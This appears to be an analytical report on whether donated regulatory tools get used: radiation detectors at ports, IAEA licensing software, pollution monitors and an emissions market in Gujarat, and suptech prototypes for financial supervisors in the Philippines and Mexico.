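Thirteen countries with Megaports had reported about 155 interdictions of radioactive material by 2012. Most of the examples officials gave GAO concerned public health. Jamaica stopped contaminated scrap metal, Spain found improperly discarded medical isotopes, and Belgium intercepted 15 contaminated containers from Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident. These finds gave the recipient countries their own reason to run the equipment.

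The Dutch government replaced four donated monitors with more than 40 of its own to scan all imports and exports at Rotterdam, Europe's largest seaport. This is the clearest case of absorption in the audits, because the government took over the purpose of the gift as well as the equipment. Spain bought scanning equipment for six more seaports. But both are rich countries with well-funded customs services, so they show little about what an under-resourced agency would do.

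Georgia is a better test. Auditors visited 19 sites in Georgia, Bulgaria and Azerbaijan for GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2016). Officials in all three countries credited the donated equipment with several successful detections. One country, which the audit does not name, had 21 smuggling cases in ten years, with more than 50 convictions. Officers there had used the equipment and training to seize weapons-grade uranium. Another country reported 15 cases since 2009.

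Low income evidently does not rule out lasting use of equipment. Georgia had the second-lowest income of the 14 countries on the auditors' shortlist, and it had taken over responsibility for its equipment in 2012, six years after GAO reported on the uncalibrated detector.

The evidence is limited because the auditors chose countries partly for being near smuggling routes and relied on officials' accounts of what the equipment had contributed. Nobody compared these borders with similar ones that had no donated detectors. Still, a seizure that ends in a conviction is much better evidence of use than an installation. Being close to nuclear material may also explain part of the success, since NNSA officials said people far from large stocks of it may not understand the threat as well.

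### Who pays after handover

After the 2012 audit, NNSA began to report how many sites its partners were sustaining. By then it had merged Megaports with its older programme for land borders and airports. The combined figures, from GAO, show rapid growth:

| End of fiscal year | Fixed sites installed | Mobile units supplied | Sites and units that partners sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 401 | 21 | 63 |
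| 2012 | 493 | 38 | 243 |
| 2014 | 550 | 76 | 412 |
| 2015 | 575 | 96 | 488 |

In 2015, partners paid for the upkeep of 453 of the 575 fixed sites (79%) and 35 of the 96 mobile units (36%). The share for mobile units may be low because many were new. Only 38 existed at the end of 2012, so most of the others were still within the usual period of US support.

The 79% needs a larger correction because it includes sites in Russia. About 45% of the programme's sites, roughly 260, were there, and Russia had taken over all of them by 2013. Russia ended most nuclear security cooperation with the United States in December 2014, and NNSA no longer knew the condition of any of these sites. Nobody in the programme could therefore check more than half of the 453 sites counted as successes. Excluding Russia from both the successes and the total lowers the share to about 60%.

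Even that figure measures who pays, and a country can pay for a monitor whose alarms nobody answers. It is better than counting installations, but it would not have revealed the problem in Panama.

The expected handover date kept slipping. In its budget request for 2013, NNSA expected to finish transferring responsibility to its partners in 2017, but three requests later it expected to finish in 2023. War caused some delays, as in Ukraine, where fighting destroyed 29 portal monitors. Others had more ordinary causes. A government reorganisation in one country delayed the handover of 15 sites by a year or more, and the director of one partner agency lost his post the day after the auditors interviewed him.

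Three years was enough for only some countries. In 2012 NNSA expected Bangladesh, Djibouti and Kenya to need more help, and all three were still receiving it in 2016. Sri Lanka and Colombia had asked for extensions and took over in 2014. NNSA also started helping partners estimate when parts would wear out and what replacements would cost, but its programme plan still had no goals for the period after handover. According to GAO's online record, NNSA used the new measure through fiscal year 2016.

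### Free software for radiation regulators

Detectors are used to find radioactive material that has escaped control. A radiation regulator tries to prevent such escapes by licensing the hospitals, factories and laboratories that use radioactive sources, which requires an accurate register of who holds which sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives regulators free software, the Regulatory Authority Information System (RAIS), for keeping records of facilities, sources, licences and inspections. A newer version, RAIS+, followed in 2023.

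RAIS has an advantage over a portal monitor because it doesn't add a new task. A regulator already has to issue licences and plan inspections, and the software can replace the paper files or spreadsheet used for that work. If RAIS makes the work easier, staff have a reason to use it without outside pressure.

The price of the software is only a small part of what it takes to adopt it. Staff have to move existing records into the new system, and any gaps or duplicates will carry over unless someone fixes them. Staff also have to adapt the software to national licence types and procedures, and train colleagues to use it. They may have to repeat some of this work when a new version is released.

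After that, the register is reliable only if staff keep it up to date. If a hospital disposes of a source and nobody records the disposal, the software will still list the source. A count of countries that have installed RAIS would therefore be weak evidence of how many have a reliable register. The IAEA does not appear to publish a count of countries that keep their registers current.

The IAEA has also tried to make its online self-assessment tool, eSARIS, less work to use. The tool helps a country compare its regulatory system with the IAEA's safety standards, and the agency cut the number of questions by 75%. If each question takes the same time to answer, an assessment that once took an official eight weeks would now take two, though the saving is smaller if the remaining questions are the hard ones. The IAEA has to shorten the tool only once to save time for every regulator that uses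 it.

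## Pollution monitoring in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator and a team of economists used lotteries to decide which factories got more inspections, which connected a new monitoring device first, and which came under new rules. This allowed the kind of comparison that is missing for the radiation detectors. The results make it possible to judge separately whether a tool works, whether the regulator uses it, and whether the outcome improves.

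The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), sends inspectors to factories to check the particulate matter (dust and soot) in their chimney gas, usually against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. It can close a plant that breaks the rules, but it can carry out only a few inspections, and about half of the plants get less than one a year.

Factories bought the monitors themselves, and the economists helped the board with technical standards, new rules and training rather than giving it free monitors.

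### More inspections

An obvious remedy for too few inspections is to pay for more. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the board to double the inspection rate for a group of plants, which brought them up to the prescribed minimum. These plants were chosen at random, whereas inspectors normally choose which plants to visit.

Compliance rose only slightly. In the 2014 working-paper version, Duflo and colleagues reported that the board was more than twice as likely to inspect plants in this group as other plants, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But they also found that the board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters.

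Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board already knowing roughly which plants to inspect. When inspectors chose their own targets, the plants they expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits a year. The board also kept most of its penalties for extreme cases, so a random visit that found a moderate violation rarely cost the plant much. The researchers estimate that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost the plant about half as much as one outside that group.

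The researchers then used a model of the board's decisions to simulate other ways of assigning inspections. In these simulations, inspections that the board targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. If 100 targeted inspections removed 300 tonnes of pollution, for example, adding 100 random inspections would remove about 100 more. Doubling the number of inspections would therefore increase the amount removed by only about a third.

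This finding is a reason for caution about replacing officials' judgement with a standard procedure. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the board had poor information on pollution, and their model predicted that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Monitors without penalties

A *continuous emissions monitor* sits in a chimney and sends readings to the regulator's server all day, whereas a manual sample covers about half an hour. India had no technical standards for these devices until 2013. According to the University of Chicago, the board began requiring plants in Surat, a large textile city, to install them in 2014.

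The plant buys a monitoring device suited to its chimney, and the vendor installs it and connects it to the server. At this point the device sends only raw readings. An environmental laboratory then takes a manual sample from the same chimney, and software uses the sample to work out how to convert the readings into amounts of particulate matter. Without this calibration, the board would have little idea from the readings how much a plant was emitting.

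The board and the economists tested the monitors in a trial with 373 plants in Surat, using a lottery to decide which plants joined first. EPIC India, part of the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that the board sent more letters and warnings to plants with monitors. Emissions fell a good deal across the whole sample, but plants with monitors did not emit less than plants without them.

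What happened after a bad reading may explain this. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, describe a series of steps that became more severe each week. To save staff time, the board concentrated on the five plants with the worst readings:

| Weeks in a row among the five worst | What the board did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sent an automatic text message and email |
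| 2 | Sent an automatic email and a letter |
| 3 | Held a meeting with the plant |
| 4 | Visited the plant and took a manual sample |
| After the visit, if the sample was over the limit | Issued a notice requiring the plant to explain itself |

A plant that ranked sixth every week would never have received a message about its emissions under this scheme. The worst plants had about a month to clean up before an inspector arrived. The board started sending text messages in March 2018 but didn't start site visits until September, so for the first six months a bad reading led to a meeting at most.

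The law was also an obstacle, because the board could justify a penalty only with a sample taken in person. It could use the monitors' readings to decide where to send inspectors, but not to prove a violation. A score from a free AI benchmark, or an alert from suptech (software that financial supervisors use to analyse data on firms), would have the same weakness if a regulator could not rely on it in an enforcement case.

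The trial does not rule out that monitors have some effect by themselves. Greenstone and colleagues point out that the comparison plants were installing monitors too, and that the main difference was whether the readings went to the board. If owning a monitor made a plant more careful, the trial would have missed some of that effect. EPIC India adds that plants due to join later may have cleaned up early because they knew the board would soon see their emissions. The 2020 report therefore calls the effect unclear, which seems fairer than the economists' later paper, which states flatly that the monitors had no effect.

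### The same monitors with a market

In 2019 the board began using the readings to charge plants for their pollution. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment with 318 large plants in and around Surat, most of them burning coal or lignite. All 318 had to install monitors. A lottery placed 162 in a new emissions market and left the other 156 under the old rules.

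The board capped the total weight of particulate matter that plants in the market could emit. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram during a period of four to six weeks. The board gave away permits for 80% of the cap and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade permits with each other. At the end of each period, a plant needed enough permits to cover its emissions.

Plants that held too few permits paid a fine of 200 rupees for each kilogram they were short. This was at least twelve times the market price of a permit, which ranged from 5 to 16 rupees. Plants also had to pay a deposit, 200,000 rupees for most, from which the board could take the fine.

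The board enforced these rules from the start. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kg but held permits for only 1,456 kg, and it had not paid its deposit. The board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, or 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kilograms its permits did not cover.

Over ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. The figure would have been 97% without the extra permits the board gave some plants after a COVID-19 lockdown. Only 66% of the same plants had met the old limit before the market began, but the percentages are not quite comparable because plants could meet the new rule by buying permits, while the old limit required cleaner smoke.

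The effect on emissions is better evidence, because it compares market plants with the others over the same months. Greenstone and colleagues estimated

$$\log(P_{it}) = \beta_1 T_i + X_i'\beta_2 + \alpha_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $P_{it}$ is the weight of particulate matter that plant $i$ emitted in month $t$, and $T_i$ is 1 for market plants and 0 for the others. $X_i$ holds characteristics such as boiler size, $\alpha_t$ allows for differences between months, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The effect of the market as a proportion of emissions is $e^{\beta_1}-1$.

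The size of the effect depends on how one treats months without readings:

| Treatment of months without readings | $\beta_1$ | Reduction in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | −0.193 | 18% |
| Use the plant's own average from other months | −0.282 | 25% |
| Use the average for plants in the same group that month | −0.316 | 27% |

The paper's headline range of 20% to 30% seems to come from reading the coefficients directly as percentages, which slightly overstates the reduction. All three estimates are statistically significant.

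Both groups had the same kind of device, so the difference between them must come from the rules that used the readings. It is harder to say which rule mattered most, because the market changed several things at once. Plants in the market could trade permits, were held to the total weight of their emissions instead of the concentration during a visit, and faced automatic fines. No group got the automatic fines without the trading, so the experiment can't show whether a simple charge for each kilogram would have worked as well.

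As well as enforcing the rules, the board used the monitor readings to set a more realistic cap for plants in the market. It had set the first cap at 280 tonnes a month by assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and emitted as much as the law allowed. The readings showed that this was too generous, and the board cut the cap in steps to 170 tonnes. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the fall in emissions partly to these cuts and partly to better compliance.

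One weakness is that the emissions figures come from the plants' own monitors. Plants in the emissions market had a much stronger financial reason to make their monitors read low than plants under the old rules did. Calibration against manual samples should catch some tampering, but probably not all of it.

### When use has no effect

The trials look quite different depending on which of the three claims one checks:

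| What changed | Did the tool work? | Did the regulator use it? | Did the outcome improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra random inspections | Yes, the visits took place and found violations | Yes, citations more than doubled | Compliance rose slightly |
| Monitors reporting to the board | Yes, though some readings were missing | Yes, the board sent more letters and warnings | No difference in emissions found |
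| Monitors with the market | Yes, with fewer gaps over time | Yes, to set the cap and impose fines | Emissions fell by about 18% to 27% |

All three would count as successes in a survey of uptake, because the board used the new information in its official work each time. But only the market led to a clear improvement. The difference seems to be whether a bad result costs the regulated firm money. A letter costs it almost nothing, and a citation may not cost it much more if penalties rarely follow.

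Every plant in the baseline survey had some smoke-cleaning equipment, as the law required, but roughly 30% still exceeded the limit. The market did not lead plants to buy significantly more equipment. Instead, they probably ran what they had more often or changed the filters sooner.

### What the market cost

Trading saves money because some plants can cut pollution more cheaply than others. In one example that Greenstone and colleagues built from real bids, one plant could remove another kilogram for about 6 rupees and a second for about 14. If the first plant removes the kilogram and sells the spare permit to the second for 10 rupees, each is about 4 rupees better off.

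The economists used 8,433 bids from the market to estimate how much it would cost each plant to cut its emissions further. They calculated that the market reduced the running costs of pollution control by 11%, compared with achieving the same total emissions under the old rules. The plants outside the market made no bids, so the estimate assumes that their costs were similar, which is reasonable because the plants were assigned by lottery.

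The 11% does not include the cost of the monitors, which is about $5,000 per plant each year. If the market expanded to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel and cut their emissions by 30%, the average plant would save about $650 a year on pollution control. If it had to pay for its own monitor, it would be about $4,350 a year worse off.

Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the longer lives resulting from a 30% cut in emissions would be worth 26 to 215 times the total cost, depending on how deadly they assume the pollution to be. For a 10% cut, the most cautious assumption gives a value of 10 times the cost. The benefits go to everyone who breathes the air, so plants have little reason to buy monitors unless the law requires it.

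### Missing readings and upkeep

A monitor may stop sending data because the device breaks, the power fails or the internet connection goes down. It may also stop because the plant's managers do not want the board to see what the plant is emitting. The board cannot easily tell whether a stoppage is deliberate.

In the monitor trial, the board dealt with missing readings much as it dealt with high emissions. It texted every plant that sent no data for a week. Among the rest, it texted the five with the most gaps, if they had sent less than 85% of their readings. Further weeks of missing data led to letters, meetings and visits, which all took staff time.

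The market's software filled each gap in a plant's readings with an assumed emission rate, which increased with the share of missing data. If a plant emitted 1,000 kg a month but lost 30% of its readings, and the software filled the gap at twice the plant's normal rate, the plant would need permits for 1,300 kg. Fixing the monitor would reduce that to 1,000 kg, so the plant would have an incentive to keep it working even if the board never sent anyone to check.

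Market plants reported more of their data throughout the experiment. Plants outside the market largely caught up, and average weekly reporting rose above 85% by the end. But 20 of the 156 plants outside the market (13%) did not provide a single day of readings during the experiment, compared with 6 of the 162 market plants (4%). The emissions estimates exclude all 26.

Gaps in the data can also create false trends. Before the market began, average emissions appeared to fall in both groups because large plants had started reporting first and smaller ones joined later. A regulator that looked only at the average could easily have concluded that pollution was falling.

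When the market restarted after the lockdown, many plants were still closed and sending no data, so the software's automatic rule assigned them high emissions. The board accepted their complaints and gave them extra permits. Without them, 37 plants would have broken the rules, even though many of them were shut.

The plants bore most of the cost of upkeep. Greenstone and colleagues assume that a monitor costs $12,000 and lasts four years, a shorter life than manufacturers usually claim but one that matches the experience of some plants in Surat. The purchase price is then $3,000 a year, and the remaining $2,000 of the annual cost is presumably for running and maintaining the device. Dividing that $2,000 by the purchase price would give an r-coefficient of about 17%.

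Private companies emerged to maintain the monitors. Slides from GPCB (2021) describe a website and phone app that vendors could use to check the monitors and arrange repair visits. Officers used the same system to find plants that were breaking the rules. The board still had to run the system and act on the data, but it did not have to repair hundreds of monitors itself.

Other parts of India had monitors but no rules that relied on their readings. A 2014 national requirement for monitors covers large plants in 17 industries, but regulators mostly do not use the readings for enforcement. CEEW's *Assessing Effectiveness of India's Industrial Emission Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes the devices as "mandatory but without legal sanctity". CSE, a research organisation in Delhi, considers data quality a major challenge. In the Madhya Pradesh state government's slides, *Evaluation-CEMS Performance*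 (2018), officials warned that plants could tamper with the readings because the system had no legal backing.

### Expansion and the role of the economists

Gujarat's board was unusually willing to work with researchers. Many regulators would not allow a randomized trial of their work, but the board had already changed its rules because of an earlier experiment with the private auditors who check factories' pollution. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the revised scheme of 2015 assigns auditors to plants at random and pays them a fixed fee.

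The economists also proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, nine years before trading started in Surat, and helped write the rules. They sit on the committee that oversees the market, along with officials from the board, the company that runs the trading and the local textile association. In a press statement quoted by The Wire, Michael Greenstone described the collaboration with the board as continuing. There has been no clear handover, so the experiment shows what the board could do with expert help but not whether it could run the market alone.

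The results also come from one city, and mostly from textile plants. Particulate matter is fairly easy to regulate in this way because a device can measure it in kilograms, a unit everyone agrees on. Regulators of AI systems have no comparable unit for most of the harms they worry about.

The board nonetheless expanded the scheme after the experiment by bringing the comparison plants into the market. In 2025, Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* reported that the programme had run for more than five years. Trading did not always put much pressure on plants. When some stayed closed or cut their hours after the COVID-19 wave of 2021, permit prices often fell to the minimum.

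In April 2022 the board announced a second market, in Ahmedabad. Loktej's *गुजरात प्रदूषण नियंत्रण बोर्ड सूरत की उत्सर्जन व्यापार योजना (ईटीएस)* says that the board had chosen about 200 plants and that installation of their monitors had begun. It puts the reduction in Surat at 18%, the same as the lowest estimate from the experiment.

Neighbouring Maharashtra has since launched a market for sulphur dioxide emissions, according to Hindustan Times' *State launches India's first SO2 Emissions Trading Scheme*. It covers 17 industrial sectors and also relies on continuous monitors. Maharashtra's regulator is working with the University of Chicago and J-PAL, the research network that helped build the Surat market, so it too is starting with considerable outside help.

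## Software for financial supervisors

The RegTech for Regulators Accelerator (R2A), a donor-funded programme that built software for financial supervisors, planned only eight to fourteen months for each project, whereas the economists who helped Gujarat's pollution board stayed for more than a decade. R2A worked with the central bank of the Philippines and with Mexico's banking and securities commission, the CNBV, and had three prototypes by August 2018.

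Financial supervisors check that banks and other financial firms obey the rules and are not about to fail. Much of this work is collecting data from the firms and looking for signs of trouble, so it is well suited to supervisory technology (suptech). These supervisors are often better funded than other regulators, so if they struggle to turn a free prototype into a working system, regulators with less money probably will too.

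### Bank reports in Manila

At the end of 2017 the Philippines had 587 banks. The central bank required them to fill in more than 240 spreadsheet templates with more than 100,000 data points in total. *An API-based Prudential Reporting System for the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP)* (di Castri, Grasser and Kulenkampff, 2018) describes how banks prepared these files by hand and sent them by email or through a web portal. Officials then reviewed the results of automatic checks by eye and wrote back to the banks about errors, which left them less time to analyse the banks.

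In the new system, a bank's computer sends a single encrypted file of raw data straight to the central bank's computer. The software runs about 7,000 checks on the file, returns it to the bank if it fails any, and calculates the financial ratios. Banks no longer have to send figures the central bank can calculate, which cuts the number of data points from about 107,000 to about 50,000.

R2A used the same seven steps for all its projects:

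| Step | Purpose | What happened in Manila |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inception | Get a commitment from the head of the authority | The governor signed a letter promising staff and resources |
| 2. Use case | Choose a problem | Staff chose bank reporting and, as a separate project, a complaints chatbot |
| 3. Governance | Agree on roles, scope and timetable | The partners allowed twelve months for a prototype |
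| 4. Design | Show with dummy data that the idea is feasible | The team planned a test with two reports and two banks |
| 5. Resourcing | Find a company to build it | Fifteen applicants competed for $100,000, and CRT-Pinecone of Croatia won |
| 6. Prototyping | Build, test and revise | CRT-Pinecone delivered in July 2018 |
| 7. Production | Decide whether to launch | The central bank began work on a version for all banks |

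The project charter excluded a finished product, so R2A paid to find out whether the system could work and left the central bank and its supplier to decide whether to build the full version. This is a reasonable way to spend $100,000, since a prototype can save an authority from buying an expensive system it doesn't need. But the costs that earlier donors underestimated (staff, repairs, replacements) mostly begin at the seventh step.

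The tests were also much easier than production would be. Both test banks, JPMorgan Chase and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, were large. Of the Philippines' 587 banks, 544 were thrift, rural or cooperative banks, and many of those would presumably have found it harder to connect their systems, though they have simpler reports to file. The retrospective also describes the test data inconsistently, as mock data supplied by the banks in one passage and as "live data" used in repeated tests in another.

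Processing a submission took more than 1,800 seconds on average under the old system and about 10 seconds with the prototype. Both figures exclude manual workarounds, although manual checking was one of the main complaints about the old system. The 180-fold improvement therefore applies only to automated processing, and officials' time savings could be larger or smaller.

R2A also made the purchase easy. The central bank and CRT-Pinecone each signed a contract with R2A's fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, rather than with each other, which sped up the project and reduced the risk for both. As a result, the central bank had not yet taken the system through its own purchasing rules, which it might have to do for the full version. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* reports that 44% of surveyed financial authorities named procurement as an important obstacle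 to suptech. Of the 23 suppliers who answered a separate questionnaire, 87% said procurement made doing business with authorities harder.

### A chatbot and a money-laundering tool

The second Philippine prototype dealt with complaints from bank customers. Previously, people had to phone, write or visit an office, and most complaints came from around Manila. According to *A Chatbot Application and Complaints Management System* (di Castri, Grasser and Kulenkampff, 2018), the Canadian company Sinitic won a $100,000 prize that R2A offered for a chatbot that worked within four months. Customers could write to the chatbot in English or Tagalog through Facebook Messenger, a web page or text messages. The chatbot sorted each complaint into one of ten categories, and staff took over those it could not handle.

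Sinitic first tried to train the chatbot on the central bank's old emails and complaint records, but they contained too much irrelevant and duplicate material. It had to use conversations from the tests instead. A supplier working from abroad could not have known this from a written specification. Other regulators' archives probably have similar problems.

The Mexican prototype was for anti-money-laundering supervisors at the National Banking and Securities Commission (CNBV). The CNBV had 82 full-time supervisors for 3,300 financial firms, about 40 firms each, and considered around 2,000 of the firms medium or high risk. It kept past records on paper and roughly 1,200 CDs. *An AML SupTech Solution for the Mexican National Banking and Securities Commission* (di Castri, Grasser and Kulenkampff, 2018) describes how a local company, Gestell, built a system that collects transaction data directly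 from the firms, stores it in one place and searches it for suspicious patterns.

Gestell's own figures on the time saved are spectacular:

| Task | Before | With the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Find transactions to low-tax jurisdictions | 1.5 working weeks | 0.01 seconds |
| Find transactions by minors, people over 80 and very new companies | 1 working week | 3 minutes |
| Calculate delays between detecting a transaction and raising an alert | 3 working weeks | 15 seconds |
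| Find alerts that a firm never sent to its committee | 4 working days | 0.03 seconds |

The new times seem to cover only searches of data already in the system, while the old ones probably also include getting the data off CDs and into a usable form. Even so, a supervisor who can run a search during a phone call will ask questions that nobody would spend three weeks answering.

The prototype speeds up the CNBV's searches but does not add staff to act on the results. It added 12 possible kinds of alert to the existing 45, and someone has to look into each alert. Customs officers with donated radiation detectors had the same problem when alarms outnumbered staff. Better targeting might reduce the work by showing that some firms don't need a visit, but the tests before delivery did not measure this.

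### What happened to the prototypes

The three retrospectives date from August 2018, so they describe the projects just before or just after handover. They differ in how far each authority had got:

| Prototype | Arrangements for upkeep | Progress towards full use |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reporting, Philippines | The supplier and R2A trained staff, and a service contract might still be needed | Central bank working on a version for all banks |
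| Complaints chatbot, Philippines | Staff had training, and the central bank kept Sinitic on to service the chatbot | Ready for a formal launch |
| Money-laundering tool, Mexico | General capacity building, with no named maintainer | CNBV beginning to explore a national version |

Even the chatbot's status is uncertain. One passage says the central bank "was able to formally launch" it, but the conclusion still calls the roll-out "upcoming".

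The retrospectives are useful for understanding how the projects worked, but they are weak evidence that the projects succeeded. Simone di Castri, a founder of R2A, co-wrote all three. All three say, in nearly the same words, that the prototype satisfied everyone involved, and some passages seem to have been copied between documents without much checking. The chatbot retrospective at one point describes the chatbot as an anti-money-laundering tool, and the Mexican one says its anti-money-laundering tool streamlined complaints.

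R2A later reported that two of the three prototypes received further investment "to be fully deployed", but did not name them. The chatbot seems likely to be one of them because the central bank had already kept its supplier on, though this is a guess. Further investment is a better sign than delivery, since somebody other than the original donor may have thought the tool worth paying for, but it doesn't show that staff used the tools.

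R2A closed in September 2020 and stopped updating its website, so its record covers at most 26 months after the prototypes arrived. That is less than the three years of support that US officials gave to ports with radiation detectors. The record can't show whether the supervisors kept the software running on their own.

The suppliers were small, with 10 employees at CRT-Pinecone and 14 at Sinitic, which would have mattered for upkeep. The chatbot also relied on Sinitic's proprietary language software, on a local phone company for text messages, and on Facebook. If any of the three companies changed its product or went out of business, the central bank would have to adapt the chatbot or replace part of it. Sinitic partly reduced this dependence by giving staff an editor to change the chatbot's replies without a consultant. The Mexican tool used open-source components without licence fees,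 and its supplier was local. That should make it easier for another company to take over, provided the CNBV has someone who understands the system well enough to hire one.

A prototype can be useful even if it never goes into production. In Mexico, the project needed many more data connections than the partners had planned, and the CNBV changed its views on data storage and cloud computing along the way. Cohen and Levinthal would call this knowledge absorptive capacity, and it could help the commission judge the next system a company offers it. But the commission will keep the knowledge only if the people who took part stay or have taught their colleagues.

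### How many supervisors use suptech

R2A's staff and methods helped create the Cambridge SupTech Lab at the University of Cambridge, which has surveyed financial authorities since 2022. In the survey's 2025 edition, 197 authorities in 140 countries had at least one suptech tool in operation, up from 54 authorities in 2022 (Wellington and Resch, 2025, *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*).

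This probably overstates the growth, because the total also depends on how many authorities the Cambridge SupTech Lab has heard from. The Lab's *The SupTech Pulse Bi-Weekly Newsletter 16* gives 171 authorities with working tools in 2024, but only 139 authorities answered that year's survey. The total must therefore include authorities that did not answer in 2024, most likely drawn from the 228 that had answered at least once in three years. If so, an authority that reported a tool in 2022 and dropped it in 2023 could still be in the total. The count of US-supplied "operational" ports had the same defect.

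Percentages avoid the problem of a growing pool, but they have jumped around from year to year:

| Survey | Authorities that answered | Advanced economies with suptech | Emerging and developing economies with suptech | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 134 | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| 2023 | 64 | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| 2024, early results | 127 | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| 2024, final report | 139 | Not available | Not available | 14 |
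| 2025 | 120 from emerging economies, plus others | 85% | 53% | 32 |

The 2025 percentages come from *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a July 2026 brief by CGAP, a think tank housed at the World Bank. Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025), citing the final 2024 report, gives a gap of 14 percentage points between richer and poorer countries. By 2025, the gap appears to have more than doubled, to 32 points. But Wellington and Resch, who use the same 2025 edition as CGAP, write that emerging economies are helping to close it.

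Different authorities answer the survey each year, which could explain much of the change in reported suptech use. The first survey covered 134 authorities, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CCAF Publishes State of Suptech Report, Regulators Step Up Utilization of Technology* (2023), and the second covered 64, according to the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *SupTech Intelligence* page. Di Castri, Grasser and Ongwae report that the share of advanced-economy authorities with suptech rose from 50% to 79% between the two surveys. Supervisors do not buy software that fast. Di Castri and colleagues also give an overall share of 59% for 2023, which implies that only about 13 of the 64 authorities were from advanced economies. One more authority with a tool would therefore raise the advanced-economy share by nearly 8 points.

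The share of authorities in emerging economies that have suptech can fall even if none of them gives up a tool. Suppose 90 of these authorities answered in 2024 and 52 of them (58%) had suptech. If 30 more answered in 2025 and 12 of those had it, the share would drop to 64 out of 120, or 53%, even though the number with suptech had risen by 12. Wellington and Resch could then be right that suptech is spreading in emerging economies, but the percentages would not support their claim that the gap is closing.

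The 2024 survey also changed its definition, counting only the most advanced tools, so its results are not strictly comparable with those for 2023. The 2024 figure fell from 17 points in the early results to 14 in the final report, after the Lab added 12 respondents and possibly changed which sample it used.

Sources also differ on what the 85% and 53% measure. CGAP's summary says they are the shares of authorities that use *AI-powered* suptech, while the body of the brief says they are the shares that use suptech of any kind. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) adopts the second reading, which must be nearly right. The brief also reports that 30% of emerging-economy authorities are piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis, so 53% could use AI only if almost a quarter had gone well beyond that stage.

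Authorities in advanced economies were ahead in all five sets of results, so a real gap very likely exists. How large it is and whether it is growing or shrinking are much less certain. Surveying the same authorities repeatedly would settle the question better than adding new authorities.

### Which authorities have more tools

A tally of authorities with at least one tool counts a supervisor with a single complaints dashboard the same as one with forty systems. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, examines both whether an authority has any suptech and how much it has. It uses the Lab's 2024 survey, which provided enough data on 112 authorities in 97 countries, with staffs of about 30 to 20,000 people.

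The survey listed 104 possible uses of suptech, such as stress testing or detecting insider trading. For each use, authorities reported whether they had a proof of concept (a test of whether the idea is feasible), a working prototype, or a tool deployed in their operations. The average authority had 4.7 proofs of concept, 2.8 prototypes and 6.9 deployed tools. Many had none, and one had 45 deployed tools.

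An average over such uneven data hides a lot. If authorities have six tools on average, 60% of them might have ten each and the rest none, or all of them might have six. Gambacorta and colleagues therefore used a *hurdle model*, which has two equations. The first gives the probability that authority $i$ gets over the hurdle of having at least one tool at a given stage:

$$\Pr(Y_i > 0) = \frac{e^{X_i\beta}}{1+e^{X_i\beta}}$$

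Here $Y_i$ is the number of tools, and $X_i$ contains the authority's size, its type, its region and measures of the country's financial development. The second equation covers only the authorities that got over the hurdle and gives the probability that they have exactly $y$ tools:

$$\Pr(Y_i = y \mid Y_i > 0) = \frac{f(y;\mu_i,\alpha)}{1-f(0;\mu_i,\alpha)}, \qquad \mu_i = e^{Z_i\gamma}$$

The function $f$ is the negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts that vary widely, and $\alpha$ sets how widely they vary. Dividing by $1-f(0)$ scales up the probabilities of having one or more tools so that they add up to one when zero is excluded. For example, if $f$ gave a 20% chance of no tools and a 16% chance of one tool, an authority known to have at least one tool would have a 16/80, or 20%, chance of having exactly one. $Z_i$ includes everything in $X_i$, plus how the authority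 organises its suptech work, whether it has a dedicated unit, what strategies it has adopted, and whether it is in an advanced economy.

An authority's size made no detectable difference to whether it had a deployed tool or to how many it had. An authority with twice as many employees was about 6 percentage points more likely to have at least one working prototype, but this result is significant only at the lenient 10% level. These findings are mildly encouraging for small regulators. However, size was measured by total employees, using LinkedIn figures checked against official sources, and a large authority may have very few people who can maintain software.

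About half of the authorities had a dedicated suptech unit. Those that did had on average 6.5 more deployed tools (95% confidence interval roughly 2.5 to 10.5) and 3.8 more proofs of concept than similar authorities without one.

Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that size matters for starting advanced projects, and that having a unit matters most for deploying tools. This contrast comes partly from how they set up the model. They included the unit only in the second equation, so they could not test whether a unit also helps an authority get its first tool. They limited the first equation to characteristics that they assumed suptech does not influence, such as size and region. This precaution is sensible, but they did not apply it to the second equation, even though suptech could influence whether an authority has a unit.

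### Strategies and the figure of 20 tools

The paper's best-known result is that authorities with institution-wide strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech use about 20 more applications than authorities without them. This figure is in the abstract. The estimates for deployed tools in the results are less tidy:

| Strategy or combination in the model | Estimated difference in deployed tools |
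|---|---|
| Data governance | −8.1 |
| Suptech | −8.3 |
| Digital transformation | −9.4 |
| Data governance and suptech | +15.4 |
| Data governance and digital transformation | +16.4 |
| Suptech and digital transformation | +17.0 |
| All three | +24.3 |

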